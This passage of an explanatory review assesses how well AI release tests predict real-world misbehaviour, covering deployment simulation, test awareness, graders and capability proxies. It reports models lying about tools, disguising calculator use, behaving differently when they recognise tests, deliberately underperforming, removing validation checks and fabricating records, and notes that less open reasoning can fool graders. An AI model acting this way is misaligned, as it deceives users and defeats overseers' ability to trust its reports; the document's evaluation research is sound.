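*loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N*

A lower loss means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To test the difference, the team flipped the signs of the 20 category differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis.

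Large errors in common categories dominate this score. The forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking (using a browser tool for sums while presenting it as a search) worsened the simulation's score. The forecast for lying about tools improved it by almost as much as the one for fabricated facts worsened it. The effects of the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

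| Category | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

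The simulation can forecast changes that the no-change baseline can't. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast it almost exactly. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than the baseline in eight. That result is less impressive than it looks, because selecting categories with large changes puts a no-change forecast at a disadvantage. In the other nine categories, the simulation had the smaller error in only three.

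If the chat-assistant company had applied its limit of 10 per 100,000 to each of the 20 categories, the simulation would have put 17 on the correct side. It would have wrongly cleared calculator hacking and sexual content involving minors, and wrongly blocked false claims of working in the background. GPT-5.2's old rates would also have put 17 on the correct side, with one false clearance and two false blocks. On this evidence, even a company that has a simulation should compare every forecast with the last model's rate and investigate when the two disagree.

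The errors also skewed low. By the published figures, nine of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of 1.5, and none was too high by that much. A gate that used these forecasts without a margin would tend towards false clearance. Even a twofold margin would have been too small for five of the 20 categories.

### Changes made after release

The GPT-5.4 forecasts went through three versions. The team registered the original set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes used to score them. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines.

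| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Both corrections weakened the simulation's results. One mistake had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues reported this even though it weakened the case for their method, so the table is a good reason to trust their account. But only the top row is the kind of forecast a release gate needs, and it shows no clear advantage over either baseline. They also say that the final comparison with hard prompts isn't confirmatory, even though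 its p-value is below 0.05.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team found this behaviour when it later audited a simulated deployment of that model, so the audit would have given a warning before release. This is a single retrospective success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that the audit of real conversations would find no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 3 per 100,000 conversations, and it found none. Misbehaviour that common should occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. This calculation assumes that the audit always detects anything that occurs at least 10 times, and the only evidence for that is calculator hacking.

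Finding calculator hacking was easier than estimating its rate. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. To find out where such errors came from, the team also took prefixes from conversations GPT-5.4 had after release.

| Error | Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The simulation and the real product |
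| Prefix | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 simulated on its own | The conversations |
| Full | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

If each error is a ratio, the full error is the environment error times the prefix error. The two can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

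With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error (21 divided by 2.5). The team suspects that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used for real traffic, and says it has since fixed this. So realism in the software around the model, including its tools, mattered more here than changes in what users asked for.

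A company can check the simulation environment before a release by simulating the current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with the rates it already knows. GPT-5.2 was already calculator hacking at 11.0 per 100,000 in real use, so if its simulation had shown hardly any, the team would have seen that something was wrong with the browser tool.

Repairing the simulation is safer than rescaling its forecasts by the factor this check reveals, because rescaling would have improved some GPT-5.4 forecasts and worsened others. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the observed rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the 63.4 that OpenAI observed. The same correction would also have improved the forecasts for hate, violence and self-harm, but it would have worsened those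 for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

Prefix error may not stay small in future releases. These four releases were similar products with similar users, whereas a model with a major new feature would draw requests that no old conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about that kind of release. They also suspect that sampling only the most recent conversations would have worked better than the long window they chose.

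### Conversations that develop over several turns

Deployment simulation tests one reply at a time, but each reply comes at the end of a real conversation. This improves on tests made of isolated prompts, which Anthropic criticised in its recommendations of 13 November 2026. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's reason: "Humans extract harmful information from a model through gradual escalation." A model that handles the first message well may therefore handle later ones badly.

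In the paper's example, as Business Standard describes it, a user wants help with a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. No single question looks harmful. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user, so that each message responds to the tested model's last reply. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

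UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found independent evidence of the problem when it tested models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Breaking a request into a series of harmless-looking questions got more help from the models, although the institute judged that current models gave little practical help with complex crime.

A single-prompt test can miss large differences in how models handle longer conversations. In older scores, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single requests involving clear risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. On longer conversations, the scores were 56% and 86%. A gate with a 95% threshold on single prompts would have passed both models, even though Opus 4.1 did far worse on longer conversations.

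Multi-turn tests are usually small because they take more work. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test and at least 1,000 for a simple single-turn one. Even if none of 100 conversations fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, so a test of that size can't establish the chat-assistant company's 2%.

Real prefixes have a different weakness: the old model wrote the earlier replies. For example, the candidate might be more willing than the old model to help with the second step of a scam. If the old model refused at that step and the user gave up, the sample contains no third step at which the candidate could do worse. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts of Williams and colleagues. This is some evidence that the weakness matters little for average rates, but much weaker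 evidence about the few users who keep pushing after a refusal.

### When a model recognises the test

The extrapolation premise holds only if the candidate behaves with users as it does in the test. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises or reasons about being tested, can make the premise false even if the prompts are otherwise perfect.

A candidate might fail on 0.5% of the hard prompts it takes for tests and on 5% of the rest. If it recognises 90% of the gate's prompts as tests, its failure rate at the gate is 0.95%, and it passes comfortably. If users send 500 hard prompts in every 100,000 turns and the candidate never fails on anything else, the company would expect about 5 unacceptable replies per 100,000 turns. But if the candidate mistakes only 5% of users' hard prompts for tests, it produces about 24.

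Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another searched for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model's work would be overseen or graded.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | States that its alignment is being tested | Metagaming |
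|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (code repair) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (technical questions) | 98.89% | 0.000% | 0.84% |
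| MonorepoBench (coding agents) | 99.51% | 0.000% | 16.91% |

The judge often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In real use, its false alarms came mostly from people informally testing the model or wanting help with school assignments.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The judge identified almost every AIME question as a test, but metagaming was rare on those questions, and a model that recognises a maths test still has to solve the problem. The distortion is a greater worry in tests for scheming or reward hacking, where a model can behave well because it recognises the test.

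The simulated rates are close to the real ones, which is good evidence that old conversations contain few obvious signs of a test. This is weaker evidence that a model couldn't tell simulated conversations from real ones if it tried, because the judge never had to choose between the two. A model might also recognise a test without writing about it, and the monitors would miss this because they can only read what it writes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is "more prevalent than we believe".

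Models' awareness of being tested also doesn't explain why the hard prompts forecast less well. Those prompts too come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests built from production traffic don't have the awareness problem. The chat-assistant company could therefore make its gate much harder to recognise as a test by taking its 1,000 hard prompts from real logs, but the prompts would still be unrepresentative of ordinary use.

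Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) draws on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

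The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately. The difference in success rates also doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, since some warnings may be both harder to interpret and easier to ignore.

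A gate built on this test would have produced false blocks, whereas the imagined candidate above would get a false clearance. A company therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed margin, because it doesn't know which of these errors to expect. It has to make the test more realistic or compare past test results with logs, as Hsu and Arnesen did. It also has to repeat this work for new models because, according to Infobae, OpenAI says that models detect tests better with each generation. A new model may therefore detect a test that its predecessor didn't.

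### Simulating tools

Agents are the hardest to test realistically. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be more realistic, but the model could then cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, such as leaking data or damaging something.

OpenAI's answer is to have another model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

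- the original session, so that an identical call gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judge pairs of sessions with the same beginning, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, which is about what it would get by guessing.

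The result is impressive but depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 powered both the judge and the tool simulator, and the team tuned the two prompts against each other over eight rounds. A stronger model might notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed, and Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation built from real conversations. The sample also included only sessions for which the team had the complete state of the code. The original session helps least when the candidate takes a different route from its predecessor, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

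A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own Codex sessions, it reported misalignment rates just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories, but the study doesn't report whether this was true.

OpenAI argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as in kind. After incidents with a model that could work for long periods, it paused the model's internal use and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it also rebuilt its monitoring at that time, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

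### Using public conversations instead

Only a company with users has private conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a substitute that outsiders can use, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published.

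The researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the replies' failure rates with those in real use. Forecasts for three GPT-5 releases were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time. The new replies also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, even though no conversation from 2023 could have contained that fault.

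This is enough for an outsider to notice that a fault exists and judge very roughly how common it is, but not enough for a strict limit. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

For six categories of agent-related faults, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably dominate that average, because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories. The likely cause is that the sampled conversations had little in common with agent work, such as spending an hour editing files. About two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages, and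 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and detection of concealed uncertainty worsened most. So for most of these faults, old conversations are a bigger obstacle to outsiders than hidden reasoning.

Public data allow comparisons between companies. The researchers gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was OpenAI's o3, which could have the same bias. Both rankings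 might also reflect general quality more than serious misalignment.

### One grader on both sides

Comparing a forecast with an outcome tests the forecast, but not the grader that produced both numbers. Let *r* be the true rate of bad replies, *c* the share of them that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The recorded rate is

*recorded rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)*

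If the true rates before and after release are equal, the recorded rates will agree for any values of *c* and *f*. Suppose the chat assistant really gives 20 unacceptable replies per 100,000 and the grader catches half of them. The company forecasts 10, observes 10 and concludes that it has met its limit, although the true rate is twice the recorded rate.

A change in the model can make this worse. Several of OpenAI's graders check the model's reasoning for dishonesty. If a new model reasons less openly, *c* falls in both the simulation and real use. The forecast and the logs would then both show an improvement, even though users might be getting more dishonest replies than before. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders in earlier work and say that the graders may be imperfect, but agreement between forecast and outcome does not validate them any further.

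The chat-assistant company therefore still needs blind human labels to test the grader. User complaints and incident reports are a further check because they don't depend on the grader. Adversarial audits can find faults that no grader was designed to detect. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating records. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes, such audits depend on the auditors' methods and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

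OpenAI also chose the categories, wrote the graders and held the data for a study of its own method. The team published an unfavourable main result, which counts in its favour, but nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on the private conversations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an outside research organisation, will work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

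The four outside assessors are Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. An assessor could most usefully check deployment simulation by regrading a sample of both the simulated and the real replies with graders that OpenAI didn't write.

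## Gates for harms that are too rare or too severe to observe

A company can check its forecast of dishonest replies because some users will get them, and it can count them in its logs. This method doesn't work for a forecast that a model won't help someone start a pandemic. In most years no such pandemic would happen even with a poor gate, so the absence of one is little evidence that the gate works. The first evidence that the gate had failed would be the catastrophe itself. Criterion evidence, which compares test results with independently measured outcomes, is therefore unavailable for the harms where wrongly clearing a model would do the most damage.

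### What a clean record can rule out

Running more trials helps less than one might expect. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the exact form. The shortcut is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where doctors have to state the risk of a complication that no patient has had yet.

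| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Events this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 per 100 million | 1 |

The hypothetical chat assistant sends 20 million replies a day, so it reaches 100 million uses in five days. If it passes a million trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per million, or 60 events a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. If the company worries about ten separate harms and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, it has to limit each bound's chance of error to 0.5%, which raises each bound to about 5.3 per million.

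The bound also assumes that the trials are independent draws from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains one odd phrase. It could complete a million trials that don't include the phrase without a failure, then fail for every user who copies the phrase from a forum.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how rare a harm can be before clean results are no longer worth collecting. Suppose testers can run at most 100,000 prompts and want to know whether a model produces a harm at a given rate or at half that rate. A clean result at least halves the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 per 100,000. For rarer harms, the paper recommends looking for another kind of evidence rather than building a larger benchmark.

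Some statistical methods try to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets limits on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The number of kinds seen exactly once is a useful clue, because many such kinds suggest that others remain unseen. If 3,000 sessions produced six kinds of failure exactly once each, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next session brings a new kind at 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. The paper tested its limits by sampling from a fixed set of 4,961 software-engineering sessions, so the right answer was known, but a company has no such list of next year's sessions. The estimate also ignores severity, so a new formatting error counts the same as a new way to sabotage a server.

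*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the query volume of a full deployment. The method needs test queries that reach the extreme tail of the risk distribution, and future queries that resemble past ones. These assumptions are reasonable for millions of ordinary users, but less so for a few attackers who write queries unlike past ones.

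### Attempts that build on one another

The rule of three treats each use as a separate chance of disaster, but someone planning a serious attack makes many attempts and may keep what they gain from each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a series of milestones. Testers start an AI agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and record whether the agent gets past it.

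Suppose the task has four milestones, the agent has a 1% chance of passing each one, and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 1 in 100,000. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing is about 99%.

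The same test record can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider ten runs at each of four milestones, all failures. With 97.5% confidence, this record limits the chance of completing the task to 1% for up to 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but for only 10 attempts if progress survives. A gate result of "0 of 40" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker keeps progress after a failure.

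Both results rest on what the paper calls the transport assumption, that in real use, no matter what has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test. One good hint from a user could make this assumption false. The test doesn't check it, and more failed runs from the same prepared states wouldn't check it either, however many there were.

### The inability argument

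Because they can't observe the outcome, developers have often argued from what the model can't do. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through such an argument for cyberattacks. In outline it runs:

1. The model fails a proxy task, which is a safe stand-in for part of the harmful one.
2. The proxy is easier than causing the harm, or is a necessary step towards it.
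3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
4. Therefore the model can't help anyone cause the harm.

In their example, the feared harm is that someone without technical skill uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The model "fails" if it can't bring that person up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

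**The model fails.** A few failed runs are weak evidence of inability. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be about 26%. Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can strengthen the evidence with more runs, or by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. Human baselines can be just as unreliable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to a recent safety case, including that human baselines were so noisy that the comparison with the model reversed on two of five tasks.

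**The proxy is easier or necessary.** People tend to judge this by imagining how a person would do the harmful task, but a model might do it differently and skip the step that the proxy tests. Goemans and colleagues also worry that developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks their model happens to do badly. They suggest outside review of the choice, and experiments that measure how well people of known skill do on the proxy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) would require proof that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before anyone extends its findings to dissimilar ones. Its example of strong prediction is an out-of-sample *R²* above 0.25, which could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Extending the findings from the most dangerous task anyone may test to the harm itself would still rest on judgement.

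A capability test can support a gate only if the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Better prompts, tools and surrounding software can raise a model's score a great deal, and a model might also underperform on purpose. The standard check is to fine-tune the model on worked examples of the task and see whether it then succeeds. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for this purpose, but also says that researchers don't understand well when it works. The examples may teach a method that doesn't suit the model, and a state's hackers may have better examples than the testers do. Developers can leave a margin by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, but they have to guess how far below, because that depends on what attackers will invent after release.

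**Therefore it can't help.** Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the testers have thought of the relevant ways to cause harm and the model stays incapable as people add tools to it. Goemans and colleagues would monitor for new kinds of attack and take the system offline if the argument fails. They concede that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

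For a model that can barely write a working program, all four steps of the argument are still easy to believe. They become harder to believe as a model's abilities get closer to dangerous levels. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* judges that many of the objections it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own, but would do less damage to a case that also relies on safeguards. Testers can at least check safeguards by trying to break them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, already described the shift from claiming that a model can't do dangerous things to claiming that it can't do them under close watch.

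### What a failed proxy and a passed proxy show

If a proxy tests a step that the model must complete to cause the harm, failing it is evidence that the model can't cause the harm, but passing it shows only that the model can complete that step. If a proxy closely resembles the harm itself, a pass is alarming, but a failure may mean only that the task was very hard.

Some invented rates show the difference. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

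| Proxy | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary early step | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| The same step, once most models can do it | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |
| A task close to the harm itself | 50% | 1% | 11% | 93% |

In the first row, a fail is reassuring, but a pass barely changes the company's estimate of the risk. The second row shows the same proxy as models improve, when nearly all of them pass and a pass still barely changes the estimate. According to Transformer, this happened quickly with LAB-Bench, a set of written biology tests published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

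A developer can acknowledge this when it reports a pass. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that Anthropic's Mythos model exceeded the 75th percentile of human experts on one biological design task, and that Anthropic called the result "necessary but not sufficient" for the dangerous capability it was watching for.

The same logic applies to failed attempts by skilled testers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a hypothetical team that would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team lowers the odds of danger ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would in the paper's benchmark example. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure lowers the odds by only a third. As with any check, the result is informative only to the extent that dangerous and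 acceptable models produce different results, so the company has to try the same team on both.

### A randomised trial in biology

Biology has the best available test of whether proxy scores predict results in more realistic settings. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks chosen to model a workflow that could be misused. The staff judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

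Written tests had suggested that the models would help a lot. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and cite evidence that leading models outperformed experts at developing and troubleshooting protocols. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group.

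| | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to complete the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference was not significant on the primary endpoint or on any single task. However, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. A model fitted afterwards to the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

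With only nine completions in total, the trial can't show that the benchmarks were wrong and the models harmless. The ratio between the groups on the primary endpoint could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues calculate that their design had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports a 1.82-fold uplift in raw protocol scores for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. That also falls within the range for a typical task, though protocol scores and success in the lab are different measures.

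The trial gives fairly good evidence that most novices didn't complete the work even with help from models that had high benchmark scores. There are at least two possible explanations, which have different implications for a gate, and the data don't distinguish between them. Written questions may leave out hands-on skill, in which case the benchmarks overstate the danger from novices. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. Or the participants may have used the models badly, in which case better-trained users would get more help. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, but people who used the models more heavily weren't more successful at cell culture.

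The study leaves several other questions open. Its models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. They were mostly undergraduates, whereas a catastrophe might depend on one unusually able person, and an average over novices is weak evidence of what that person could do. The treatment also changed during the study, because participants got new models as companies released them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

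Even a precise estimate would not settle the release decision, because no trial of this kind measures the starting risk. A 1.4-fold rise adds far more risk when the yearly risk starts at one in a hundred than when it starts at one in a million. A company that had blocked these models because of their benchmark scores might therefore have made a false block or taken a sensible precaution.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

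Doctors have long used surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stand in for what patients care about, such as survival. The best-known warning about them comes from heart disease. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats.

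The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomised only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats, so the treatment had passed its proxy test in all of them. The trial's 1991 report compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, against 16 on placebo.

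The statistician Ross Prentice had set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. Besides predicting *T*, the surrogate must satisfy

*P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)*

In words, once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. CAST's drugs violated this condition because they suppressed the irregular beats but also killed some patients in a way that the beat count didn't reflect.

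For a release gate, the treatment is whatever the developer did to the model, the surrogate is the test score, and the true outcome is harm in use. Suppose two versions of a model both fail 1% of the tests for dangerous advice. The developer reached 1% in the first by removing the relevant knowledge, and in the second by training it on prompts much like those in the tests. If the second gives more dangerous advice to real users, the score fails Prentice's criterion, even if it predicted harm well in earlier models.

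That lesson applies even when there is no outcome data. A correlation between score and harm in past models doesn't show that lowering the score lowers the harm, and a proxy that worked for one kind of safety training has to be justified again for another. It also makes sense to look for side effects that the score would miss, as a heart drug trial would count all deaths and not just the expected kind.

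Prentice's criterion itself is harder to apply to these harms. To check it, researchers need data on *T* for treated and untreated cases at the same level of *S*. CAST could provide this data because 89 of its patients died. The chat-assistant company could attempt something similar for common faults by comparing versions that had equal scores but different training. No developer can do this for pandemics, because a study with enough events to test the surrogate would itself be a disaster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* borrows a rule from medicine that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. For catastrophes, developers can only assume that it does. Trials like Hong's still measure a surrogate, though the laboratory work they test is closer to the harm than written answers are.

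### Evidence about loss of control

The shortage of outcomes is most obvious for loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers can no longer predict or steer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The review used the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but set criterion validity aside, because there is no accepted standard for checking a test of, say, self-preservation.

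Three of the review's authors rated each study's construct, content and external validity. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings for each type of validity. For external validity, 24 of the 25 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient". The review called the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties. It called the evidence "speculative" for autonomous replication, where two studies had conflicting findings, and "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances.

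These labels grade the evidence and aren't probabilities, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely. Treating it as unlikely when applying a gate would turn poor measurement into a reason for release. The labels also depend on the raters. Situational awareness becomes "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. The studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results.

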